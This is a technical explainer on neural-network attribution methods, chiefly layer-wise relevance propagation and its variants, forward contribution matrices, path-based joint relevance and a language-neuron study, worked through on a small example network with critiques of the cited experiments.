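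Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, identify division by small numbers as the main weakness of LRP. Their formula for LRP-0 is open to this failure because it leaves the bias out of the denominator. When the bias is included, a ReLU neuron with a small sum also has a small activation, and its relevance under LRP-0 shrinks in proportion, so the small numbers cancel in the division. A milder problem remains when a neuron's inputs are large but nearly cancel each other, because LRP-0 still gives them large scores with opposite signs.

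### Rules for opposing contributions

The other common rules change how relevance is divided when some contributions are positive and others negative.

LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator:

R_j = sum over all k of (a_j·w_jk / (z_k + ε)) × R_k

The larger denominator reduces every message, especially those from neurons with small sums. With ε = 1 at input A, h1 passes on three quarters of its relevance because its sum is 3, while h2 passes on half because its sum is 1. The rest is lost, so LRP-ε reduces noise but doesn't conserve relevance exactly. If z_k is negative, adding a positive ε could bring the denominator closer to zero, so some versions give ε the same sign as z_k.

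LRP-γ favours positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γ·w⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, positive weights double and negative weights stay the same. Large contributions are then less likely to cancel and leave a small denominator.

LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. Each positive contribution gets α times its share of the positive total, and each negative contribution gets −β times its share of the negative total. Users choose α and β so that α − β = 1, which is meant to preserve total relevance. A common choice is α = 2 and β = 1. Nyiri and Gibaru write the condition as α + β = 1 because they count β as negative.

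The total isn't always preserved, however. With these settings, the output at A passes 4 to h1 and −2 to h2. Because h1 has no negative contributions, the negative part of the formula divides zero by zero. If software sets that part to zero, h1 receives 4 and passes on 8, and the final scores are 1.33 and 4.67, which add up to 6 instead of 2.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 avoids this problem by ignoring negative contributions. When the activations are never negative, this is the z+ rule, which LRP-γ approaches as γ grows.

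The table shows how these rules divide the output of 2 at A. Its last row uses LRP-0 between the output and the hidden layer, then z+ between the hidden layer and the features.

| Rule | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | Sum for features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 2 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 2.73 | −0.73 | 0.61 | 1.39 | 2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 2 |
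| z+ | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| LRP-0, then z+ | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With γ = 1, the contributions to y become 3 × 2 = 6 and −1, which add up to 5, so h1 gets 6/5 of 2 (2.4) and h2 gets −1/5 of 2 (−0.4). The features' contributions to h1 both double, so x1 still gets two thirds of h1's relevance (1.6) and x2 gets one third (0.8). Their contributions to h2 become 4 and −1, which add up to 3, so x1 gets 4/3 of h2's relevance (−0.53) and x2 gets −1/3 of it (0.13).

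The z+ rule assigns all of the output's relevance to h1, then divides it between the inputs in the ratio 2 to 1. It assigns none to h2, although h2 lowers the output at A.

### Why conservation doesn't choose between the rules

LRP-0, LRP-γ and z+ all conserve relevance at A, but LRP-0 ranks x2 first and z+ ranks x1 first. With LRP-γ, the ranking changes at γ ≈ 0.78, although the network stays the same. At B, all three rules give (1, 2) because the gate of h2 is closed and both features contribute positively to h1, which leaves no opposing contributions for the rules to treat differently.

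Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, show that scores can satisfy conservation without explaining how the network reached its decision. They call scores consistent if they add up to the output and none is negative. Dividing the output equally among all the pixels of an image meets this definition, and so does giving everything to the first pixel. At A, these two schemes would give (1, 1) and (2, 0).

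Banning negative scores also assumes that nothing in the input counts against the output, as Montavon and colleagues state explicitly. This assumption can be reasonable for a network that detects an object, but it is false at A, where h2 lowers the output.

Bach and colleagues also suggest that when a neuron's relevance and its sum are both positive, a larger positive contribution shouldn't receive a smaller message than a smaller positive one. This condition rules out giving all the relevance to an arbitrary feature, but still allows LRP-0, LRP-γ, z+ and even an equal split.

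### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues tried to replace this freedom with a mathematical justification. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a linear function. They expand around a root point, an input r at which the function is zero:

f(x) ≈ sum over all features i of (derivative of f with respect to x_i, taken at r) × (x_i − r_i)

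Each term in the sum is the relevance of one feature. For a network that detects buildings, a good root point would be the input picture with only the building blurred. The difference between the two pictures would then contain just the building.

Such a point is hard to find for a whole network. The search may be slow, and the nearest point may be only a tiny, meaningless change from the input. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time. They treat a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant, and look for a point where the activation reaches zero.

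For a ReLU neuron that is active, the calculation is simple. Start at the input and move along a straight line in some direction v until the neuron's sum is zero. The share of feature i is then

v_i·w_i / (sum of v_k·w_k over all features k)

Each direction gives a different rule. Moving towards the origin gives LRP-0. Lowering only the features with positive weights, each in proportion to its value, gives the z+ rule. Moving to the nearest root gives the w² rule, in which each feature's share is its squared weight divided by the sum of squared weights.

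The neuron h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) has an activation of 1 at A = (2, 1), and it is zero wherever x1 = x2. The rules correspond to these points:

| Rule | Point | Distance from A | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.37 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1 | −0.5 |
| z+ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| zB, features from 0 to 2 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
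| w² | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The point for LRP-ε isn't a root, since h2 is still 0.5 there, and that half is the part that disappears.

The w² and zB rules are for the input layer. LRP-γ and z+ assume that a layer's inputs are not negative, which is true of ReLU activations but often not of input features. The w² rule allows any real-valued inputs. The zB rule is for features with a known range, such as pixels, and keeps the root point within that range.

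Montavon and colleagues note that the w² rule resembles Garson's algorithm, with squares in place of absolute values. Unlike Garson's algorithm, it divides a relevance that depends on the input, so the scores change when the input does. Both methods depend on the units of the inputs. Under the w² rule, switching x1 from centimetres to millimetres would cut x1's share of h2 from 1/2 to 1/101.

They tested the approach on an MLP with 400 hidden neurons that detected a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The target output was 100 if the digit was present and 0 if it was not. They kept all biases at or below zero, which guarantees that every neuron has a root at the origin. When they expanded the whole network around a nearby point where the output was almost zero, the sum of the scores differed from the output by 24.5 on average. With the w² and zB rules, the difference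 was 0.0. This confirms that both rules conserve relevance, which they do by construction in this network, but it gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

### The objection about root points

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory doesn't justify the scores. They object to what happens when the expansion is repeated from layer to layer.

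Suppose a neuron with activation h has relevance w·(h − r), where r is its root. To pass this relevance down another layer, deep Taylor decomposition differentiates it. If r stays constant when h changes slightly, the derivative is w, as in the ordinary gradient. Sixt and Landgraf prove that with such locally constant roots, the decomposition reduces to a form of gradient × input.

If the root r changes with h, the derivative becomes w·(1 − r′), where r′ is the rate of that change. The theory does not limit r′, so a user could keep the root's current value and still get almost any score in lower layers by choosing how the root varies with h. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that input-dependent roots can justify any explanation.

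Practical rules avoid this freedom by ignoring part of the derivative. Samek and colleagues write the relevance of a neuron as its activation times a number c, and treat c as constant. They argue that c depends only weakly on the activations, because it combines them in two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any one activation.

This approximation is plausible for wide layers but works poorly in the example network. Under LRP-γ with γ = 1, the relevance of h1 at A is 2.4, so c = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. With h1 still at 3, c would be 1 if h2 were 0 and 0.5 if h2 were 2. Under LRP-0, c is always 1 in this layer.

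Sixt and Landgraf also object to where the roots lie. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root and the input are in the same linear region, within which the gradient is constant. The practical rules include no check for this. In a small MLP, they found that a substantial number of inputs had roots outside the input's region, where the gradient can be quite different. They add that the theory doesn't extend easily to smooth activation functions, because each added layer introduces higher derivatives.

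Samek and colleagues defend the layer-by-layer approach by arguing that a single ReLU neuron is exactly linear while it is active. This holds for the simplified relevance, where c is held constant. Sixt and Landgraf's condition applies to the actual relevance, which also depends on the rest of the network. The disagreement is therefore about whether the simplified relevance is close enough to the actual one, which may vary between networks.

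A 2020 critique co-written by Sixt found that some LRP rules give nearly the same scores after the last layer's weights are randomised. A 2022 article by Arras and colleagues defends LRP against that critique. Sixt and Landgraf tried to reproduce the article's results, but the article came before their argument about root points, which seems to have drawn no direct reply. Their argument means that a derivation from Taylor's theorem is weak evidence that LRP scores are right, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. Support for a rule therefore has to come from tests.

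### Using different rules in different layers

Many users combine several rules in one network. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-ε for the fully connected layers near the output, LRP-γ or LRP-αβ for the lower convolutional layers (which apply the same small set of weights across an image), and w² or zB for the input layer.

They argue that a rule can follow the remaining function closely and keep both signs near the output, because that function is fairly simple. Lower down, relevance has to pass through many nonlinear layers, and it is hard to separate the positive and negative effects of individual pixels. Favouring positive contributions there gives smoother scores for groups of pixels. They also prefer reference points closer to the input, since a comparison with the distant origin is more likely to bring in irrelevant factors.

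*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* follows this pattern for a network that classifies images of tissue. It uses LRP-ε with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers.

The advice is less clear for an MLP, where every layer is fully connected. The recommendation for such layers is LRP-ε, which gives scores close to (0, 2) at A when ε is small. But Samek and colleagues also suggest α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer as a default for unfamiliar ReLU networks. Applied throughout the example network, this gives (1.33, 0.67). The more important feature at A is therefore x2 under the first recommendation but x1 under the second.

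They used the α = 1 setting for the image side of a model that answers questions about pictures, including its fully connected layers, because it had done better there than a mixture of rules in earlier tests. For the part that reads the question, they used LRP-ε with ε = 0.001. On counting questions, the words most often among the three highest-scoring were "what", "how" and "many" with LRP, and "things", "objects" and "the" with gradient × input.

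The words that LRP scores highly look more sensible to people, but a network might rely on the word "things". In that case, the scores that look less sensible would be the correct ones.

Samek and colleagues suggest trying several combinations of rules and keeping the one that does best on an objective test, if one is available. The choice of rules then depends on the choice of test. The name "LRP" also doesn't identify the method used in a published study unless the study gives the rule for each layer, its parameters and its treatment of biases. Sarpong and Commey want every attribution study to report its conservation rule, among other choices.

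### Recent variants

Nyiri and Gibaru propose a single rule with no parameters, called Relative LRP or R-LRP, so that users don't have to mix rules. For a fully connected layer, it is

R_j = (a_j / n) × (sum over all k of w_jk·R_k)

where n is the number of neurons in the lower layer. The only division is by n, so small sums can't cause trouble.

At A, the rule gives 3 to h1 and −1 to h2, then 2 to each feature. The features tie, unlike under LRP-0, because the formula multiplies by a hidden neuron's activation without then dividing by that neuron's sum. A path through h1, whose activation is 3, therefore counts three times as much as an otherwise identical path through h2, whose activation is 1. The network does not weight paths this way when it computes y.

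Nyiri and Gibaru say that their rule satisfies conservation up to a factor. This factor varies with the input, since the scores add up to 2 times the output at A and 2.25 times the output at B. The property is much weaker than ordinary conservation, because any set of scores with a nonzero sum can be rescaled to match the output.

They compared the rules on a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. For each rule, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels, turned the others black, and measured the accuracy again. As they kept more pixels, accuracy soon passed 95% under every rule, so the test barely distinguished the rules. When they ranked pixels by absolute score, keeping just 5% of the pixels under R-LRP gave over 98% accuracy for every digit. They also prefer R-LRP because its top pixels cover the object well, which is a judgement about appearance.

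Other recent work leaves the rules mostly unchanged and makes them easier to apply. Existing software usually needs a rule for each type of layer, so new kinds of network require new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. DynamicLRP follows the computation graph, the record of operations that deep learning libraries already keep to calculate gradients.

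This record omits some of the values LRP needs. For example, the gradient of a + b is 1 with respect to both a and b, so the library doesn't need to store either, but a propagation rule needs both to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division by creating a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the division.

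DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation. These rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 text, image and sound models, without any model-specific code. An MLP needs only a few of these types, and older software already handles them, so DynamicLRP mainly helps with more complicated networks.

Even for single operations, we have to choose rules. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values. If we divided the output at A this way, h1 would get 1.5 and h2 would get 0.5, instead of 3 and −1. These scores still add up to the output, but h2 appears to increase it when it actually reduces it. In 2015, Bach and colleagues used almost the same formula as an example of a division that conserves relevance but is unrealistic for many problems, because every score has the same sign as the output.

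Lee and Millan Arias also measured how much the output's response differs between blurring the highest-scoring parts of an image first and blurring the lowest-scoring parts first. On the image classifier VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit, an established LRP package, scored 1.69. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP, a version of LRP designed for transformers, both scored 1.46, while gradient × input scored about zero.

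The tie is unsurprising, since they had tuned DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP. For the transformer, they set γ to 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the fully connected layers. In the example network, γ = 130 would give nearly the same scores as z+, and γ = 0.001 nearly the same scores as LRP-0, so the two settings would produce opposite rankings of x1 and x2 at A.

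## How can contributions be followed through the hidden layers?

LRP works backwards from the output to the features. One can also work forwards from the features, recording how much of each hidden neuron's activation comes from each feature.

### The contribution matrix

The record for one layer is a contribution matrix, with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Oh (2025), in *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, computes it with an algorithm called NNexplainer:

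1. Put the feature values on the diagonal of a square matrix and zeros everywhere else.
2. Multiply this matrix by the first layer's weights. Each row now lists what the features add to the weighted sum of one neuron.
3. Multiply each row by the neuron's output divided by its weighted sum. Oh calls this ratio the transformation rate and sets it to zero when the weighted sum is zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every later layer, starting from the latest matrix. The final matrix has one row per output, which holds the features' contributions to that output.

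In symbols, C_0 is the diagonal matrix of feature values, and

C_l = D_l · W_l · C_(l−1)

where W_l holds the weights of layer l and D_l has the transformation rates on its diagonal.

For A = (2, 1), the first matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying by W1 gives the rows (2, 1) for h1 and (2, −1) for h2. Both neurons are active, so both rates are 1 and these rows stay the same. The output's weights are 1 and −1, so its row is (2, 1) − (2, −1) = (0, 2).

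For B = (1, 2), the rows before the ReLU are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The sum entering h2 is −1 and h2 outputs 0, so its rate is 0 and its row becomes (0, 0). The output row is (1, 2).

Without biases, every row adds up to its neuron's activation. At A, for example, h2's activation of 1 is the sum of 2 from x1 and −1 from x2. LRP-0 gives h2 a relevance of −1 at A, which describes h2's effect on the output but not where its activation came from.

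### The same product from the other end

The output rows at A and B are the scores that LRP-0 gives, and this is no coincidence. Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a multiplier, R_k = a_k·m_k. The LRP-0 formula then becomes

R_j = a_j × (sum over all k of w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · m_k)

The ratio a_k / z_k is the transformation rate. LRP-0 therefore passes the multipliers back through the same rates and weights, and finally multiplies by the feature values. For one hidden layer and a linear output, both methods compute

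scores = W2 · D1 · W1 · C_0

NNexplainer multiplies from the right and LRP-0 from the left, which gives the same result. For ReLU neurons, each rate equals the neuron's gate, so the scores also equal gradient × input.

Oh compares NNexplainer with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that query a model on altered inputs. NNexplainer is most similar to LRP-0, and any weakness of LRP-0 scores also applies to its scores. Oh also argues that the method avoids the vanishing gradients that can affect deep networks. This is true for tanh neurons, whose rate can be much larger than their slope. For ReLU neurons, the rate equals the slope, so the method has no such advantage.

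The ratio can give a contribution the wrong sign in logistic neurons, because their output is always positive. If a neuron's only input is a feature with value 1 and weight −2, the sum is −2 and the output is 0.12, so the ratio of output to sum is negative. Multiplying the weighted input of −2 by this ratio gives the feature a contribution of +0.12, although raising the feature lowers the output.

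### What the forward direction costs

The order of multiplication affects the amount of computation. In a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, and ten outputs, working backwards from one output takes about 230,000 multiplications, because it carries only a single row of numbers. Repeating this for all ten outputs takes about 2.3 million. Working forwards takes about 27 million, because it carries 784 columns, one per feature.

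Oh gives the computational complexity as N²·(M − 1) for M layers of N neurons, but this covers carrying only one column of the matrix through the layers. With N features the matrix has N columns, so the total computation grows with N³. This hardly matters for a table with a dozen features but does for images.

The extra work is worthwhile for someone who wants the contributions to every hidden neuron, because computing them backward would take a separate pass from each neuron.

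### Missing biases

The published algorithm takes the feature values and the weight matrices as its inputs, and its formulas have no bias term. For a network with biases, the scores depend on how the software fills this gap. Take the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at the input (1.5, 0.5), where the output is 1:

| Where the software includes the bias | Sum | Output | Rate | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
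| In the sum and the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| In the output only | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Nowhere | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The first two rows match two of the bias treatments in LRP. The third gives contributions for a different network, one without the trained biases. In Oh's housing example the contributions add up to the predicted price, which would happen if the network had no biases or if the software handled biases as in the second row.

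### LICON and PLAY

*LICON* (Kasneci and Gottron, 2016) proposed an older linear weighting scheme for the contribution of input variables, which also carries a matrix forwards but gets different scores from NNexplainer. Its first matrix has ones on the diagonal instead of the feature values, and it multiplies each row by the slope of the neuron's activation function instead of the ratio of the neuron's output to its sum. *Methods for Understanding the Influence of Input Variables* (Dietl, 2018) sets out the algorithm step by step.

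| Method | Diagonal | Factor at each neuron | A | B | tanh neuron (input 5, weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNexplainer | Feature values | Output / weighted sum | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 1.00 |
| LICON | Ones | Slope | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.0002 |

LICON computes the gradient by applying the chain rule starting from the inputs, so it measures sensitivity, despite the word "contribution" in its name. The two methods agree at A only because x2 is 1 and the gradient for x1 is 0 there.

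A gradient describes only small changes. Dietl, Kasneci and colleagues (2020) try to correct this with *PLAY*, which repeats LICON at evenly spaced values of each feature, from its minimum to its maximum, while leaving the other features as they are. It then reports the mean and variance of the scores. The paper uses six values per feature.

Suppose both features in the example network range from 0 to 3. Starting from A, the six values of x1 are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient for x1 is 1 at the first two values, where h2 is inactive, and 0 at the other four. PLAY gives x1 a mean of 0.33 and a variance of 0.22. The mean is no longer zero, and the variance indicates that the effect of x1 changes over this range.

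The results were mixed. In one test, Dietl and colleagues generated 1,000 cases with five features whose correlations with the output were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and trained a network with five hidden neurons. LICON came close to the four nonzero correlations but not to the zero. PLAY gave 0.91, 0.90, 0.69, 0.48 and −1. They count this as the correct order, which it is if −1 ranks last, but the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. The test also compares the scores with correlations in the data, and a network can learn to use a feature that has no correlation with the output, so a large score for that feature isn't necessarily an error about the network.

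PLAY did better in a second test, which used logistic regression to predict the class from the scores. Its scores predicted the class better than LICON's on the artificial data and on records of German loan applicants. But scores can predict the class well without describing how the network reached its output.

Dietl and colleagues give the computational complexity of LICON as L·N³ for L layers of N neurons, and that of PLAY as P·L·N⁴ for P sampled values, because PLAY repeats the calculation for every feature. They recommend PLAY only for examining a single case in detail.

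### Paths that cancel

At A, both NNexplainer and LICON give x1 a score of zero. A feature with no connection to the output would get the same score. The contribution matrix of the hidden layer distinguishes the two cases, because x1 adds 2 to both hidden neurons. Multiplying each row by the neuron's weight to the output gives (2, 1) for h1 and (−2, 1) for h2. These are the contributions of the four paths. x1's score of zero is the sum of 2 and −2.

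Scores that refer to more than one neuron at a time are usually called *higher-order explanations*. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced relevance scores for whole paths, which it calls walks. Graph neural networks repeatedly pass information between the nodes of a graph, such as the atoms of a molecule, so a walk can visit the same node more than once. In an MLP, a walk is an ordinary path through the layers and never revisits a neuron.

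The relevance of a path is the relevance of the output multiplied by the share that each connection on the path receives. At A, LRP-0 passes 3/2 of the output's relevance to h1, and h1 passes 2/3 of its relevance to x1. The path from x1 through h1 therefore has a relevance of 2 × 3/2 × 2/3 = 2.

### Joint, marginal and conditional relevance

In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) build a general system from these path scores. They scale the output's relevance to 1, then treat relevance much like probability, except that it can be negative. The joint relevance of several neurons in different layers is the total relevance of all paths that pass through all of them. The marginal relevance of a single neuron is the total for all paths through it.

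For A, the joint relevance of each feature and hidden neuron fits in a small table, with the marginals in its last row and column:

| | x1 | x2 | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| h2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Standard LRP reports only the bottom row. Multiplying everything by the output, 2, returns the path contributions.

Conditional relevance is joint relevance divided by a marginal. The relevance of x1 given h1 is 1 / 1.5 = 2/3, so two thirds of the relevance passing through h1 goes to x1. The relevance of h1 given x2 is 0.5 / 1 = 1/2.

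The comparison with probability fails when paths cancel. A joint probability can't exceed either of its marginals, so if a marginal is zero, every joint probability in that column is zero too. Here x1 has a marginal of 0 but a joint relevance of 1 with h1. Xiong and colleagues define conditional relevance as 0 whenever the marginal it would be divided by is 0. The relevance of h1 given x1 is therefore 0, which wrongly suggests that nothing passes between them. Their multiplication law also fails, because multiplying this conditional relevance by the marginal gives 0 instead of the joint relevance of 1. The joint scores are therefore the better choice for finding hidden cancellation.

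Scaling the total relevance to 1 in every layer makes scores comparable across layers. Xiong and colleagues tested this on a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and so behaves like a very deep network. Only step 80 of 100 determined the class. They used LRP-αβ with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which multiplies the total relevance by 1.5 at each layer. Without scaling, the earliest steps received enormous scores because their relevance had passed through the most layers. Scaling made step 80 stand out clearly. Rules that already conserve relevance wouldn't have this problem.

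### Adding up paths without listing them

The 784-256-128-10 network has more than 25 million paths to each output. Xiong and colleagues avoid listing them by passing messages back from the output:

1. Give the output its relevance as a first message.
2. For each neuron in the layer below, multiply the messages above it by the shares it receives, and add up the results.
3. If the question specifies certain neurons in this layer, set the messages of all the others to zero.
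4. Continue to the lowest layer with specified neurons, and add up their messages.

The calculation can stop at that layer because the shares below it add up to 1. At A, the messages from the output are 1.5 to h1 and −0.5 to h2. Dropping h2 and passing 2/3 of h1's 1.5 to x1 gives a message of 1, which is the joint relevance of x1 and h1.

This works because the share on a connection doesn't depend on the rest of the path. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026, first presented in 2022) uses the same idea for groups of nodes in a graph. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it reduces the amount of computation from exponential to polynomial. That paper also notes that many weak paths between neurons can add up to a strong path between nodes. The strongest single path may therefore not show where most of the relevance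 flows.

The definitions assume that the contributions entering each neuron have a positive sum, which LRP-0 doesn't guarantee. At B, the contributions to h2 are 1 and −2, which sum to −1, but this causes no problem because h2 is inactive and receives no relevance.

A negative output is a more serious problem because it reverses the signs of the shares. Suppose a class has a score of −2, made up of contributions of 1 and −3. Dividing by −2 gives shares of −0.5 and 1.5, so the neuron that lowers the score has a positive share. Ordinary LRP would restore the signs by multiplying these shares by the output of −2, but scaling the output to 1 removes that correction. The z+ rule avoids negative sums by ignoring negative contributions, but in the example network this would also remove the cancellation visible in the paths.

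Xiong and colleagues give no relevance to biases. The features therefore absorb them, which can produce extreme scores.

### Concept relevance propagation

Researchers had already used the relevance that passes through chosen neurons to explain image classifiers. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) observes that even a heat map for one class can be uninformative. For a photograph of a bird, the maps may all highlight the head without showing what about the head matters. The paper's method, concept relevance propagation, runs LRP back to a hidden layer, keeps the relevance of one or more chosen neurons, sets the rest to zero, and continues to the input.

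In Xiong and colleagues' system, this is the joint relevance of an input feature, a hidden neuron and an output. For A, choosing h1 gives (2, 1) and choosing h2 gives (−2, 1), in units of the output. These are again the rows of the hidden contribution matrix multiplied by the outgoing weights.

The scores are only useful if someone knows what the chosen neuron responds to. To help work this out, a companion procedure called relevance maximisation searches a dataset for the inputs that give the neuron its highest relevance. For a tabular MLP, this would produce a list of cases for a person to compare.

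Xiong and colleagues point out that applying the method one layer at a time is a greedy search and can miss the strongest combination. Suppose one neuron has a relevance of 1, divided equally among ten neurons in the layer below, and another has a relevance of 0.6, of which 0.5 goes to a single neuron. A search that picks the most relevant neuron first would find a pair with a joint relevance of 0.1 and miss the pair with 0.5.

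### A test on handwritten digits

Xiong and colleagues tested joint relevance on a 784-256-128-10 MLP that recognised handwritten digits with 97.7% accuracy. Using LRP-0, they scored pairs of neurons, one from each hidden layer, and triples that also included a pixel. They then compared the scores with the effects of removing the same neurons. For a pair j and k, the joint removal effect is

f(all) − f(without j) − f(without k) + f(without both)

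where f is the output being explained. This is the effect of j when k is present, minus the effect of j when k is absent, so it isolates the effect that depends on both.

They also scored each set in three simpler ways: by adding the neurons' separate LRP scores, by adding their activations, and by occlusion, the drop in the output when the whole set is removed at once. The table gives the correlation of each score with the joint removal effect. The last two columns are for VGG16, a convolutional image classifier, where Xiong and colleagues scored pairs of channels and pairs of clusters of image positions.

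| Score | MLP pairs | MLP triples | VGG16 channels | VGG16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Summed LRP scores | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.332 |
| Occlusion | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Summed activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.162 |

Joint relevance leads by large margins on the MLP, but the test favours it because the test measures the interaction between two neurons, while occlusion and the summed scores measure their total effect. If one neuron matters a great deal and the other hardly at all, occlusion and the summed scores still rate the pair highly, although the joint removal effect is close to zero. Applying the formula above to occlusion would reproduce the joint removal effect exactly, with a correlation of 1. The experiment therefore shows that joint relevance can approximate a particular combination of removals without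 carrying them out, not that it is more accurate than removing neurons.

There is also a mathematical reason for the close match. In a ReLU network without biases, suppose that removing a neuron never opens or closes another neuron's gate. Removing j then deletes the paths through j, and the formula leaves only the paths through both j and k. Their sum is the joint relevance under LRP-0, times the output. The scores differ when gates switch, as they do in the example network at A if removal means setting a value to zero:

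| Pair | Joint relevance × output | Joint removal effect | Summed LRP scores | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and h1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| x1 and h2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| x2 and h1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| x2 and h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing x1 closes the gate of h2, so the removal effect for that pair is −1 instead of −2. The other pairs match.

Removing one or two hidden neurons out of several hundred probably switches few gates, which would explain the correlation of 0.947. A triple picks out a single path, whose contribution is so small that the effect of even a few switched gates can outweigh it. On VGG16, the clusters divide each layer into only eight groups, so removing one changes a large part of the network. The lead over occlusion shrinks there to 0.40 against 0.34. Xiong and colleagues also used a different rule, z+, in the convolutional layers of VGG16, and z+ doesn't match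 removal even when the gates stay fixed.

### Relevance of MLP neurons in a language model

A large language model contains many MLPs, which alternate with attention layers. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) use LRP to look for neurons in these MLPs that matter for one language in particular. Earlier researchers mostly looked for neurons that are active on text in that language, but an active neuron may have little effect on the output.

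For each text, CRANE propagates relevance back from the model's output to the MLP neurons, using the AttnLRP rules for the attention layers, and adds up each neuron's relevance over all the words. Repeating this for many texts in one language gives a distribution of relevance for each neuron. CRANE selects neurons whose distribution has high kurtosis for the target language and low kurtosis for the others. Kurtosis is high when most values are close to the average and a few are extreme. Finally, CRANE sets the selected neurons' outputs to zero and tests the model again.

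They applied this to LLaMA2-7B, with multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 0.25.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| CRANE, English | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 |

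Removing the Vietnamese neurons reduces the Vietnamese score to the level of guessing. It also lowers the English score by 0.106, almost as much as removing the English neurons does. Le and Li describe the neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it, which fits these results.

The Chinese neurons don't fit the description. Removing them lowers the Chinese score less than it lowers either of the other scores, and less than removing the same number of neurons at random does. Le and Li's selectivity measure, which is higher when the target language's score drops a lot and the others drop little, is 0.078 for the Chinese neurons and 0.153 for the random ones. Le and Li say that CRANE beats the random baseline in every setting, but it doesn't in this test. On open-ended questions, which GPT-4o graded, the Chinese neurons did better than random ones, scoring 0.458 against 0.142.

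Removing the neurons selected by LAPE, an activation-based method, had almost no effect on the multiple-choice scores. Removing its Vietnamese neurons slightly raised the Vietnamese score, to 0.383. This supports the argument that activity alone is a poor sign of importance. But CRANE differs from LAPE in both its selection statistic and its use of relevance, so relevance may not account for the whole improvement. Selecting neurons by the kurtosis of their activations would separate the effects of these two differences.

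Le and Li also removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model, which had gone through further training. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score from 0.407 to 0.287. Removing the English neurons lowered the English score only from 0.472 to 0.442, and removing the Chinese neurons left the Chinese score almost unchanged.

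## Why do other attribution methods give different scores?

LRP and the contribution matrix divide an output among the input features by following the arithmetic inside the network. Most other attribution methods compare the output with the network's output at a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Two methods with the same baseline can still give different scores because they can move from the baseline to the input in different ways.

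### What each method computes

Write f for the output, x for the input and r for the baseline.

The gradient, ∂f/∂x_i at x, measures sensitivity to small changes and needs no baseline.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − r_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i over the points r + α·(x − r), for α from 0 to 1)

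It answers how much each feature adds when all features move from the baseline to their actual values together.

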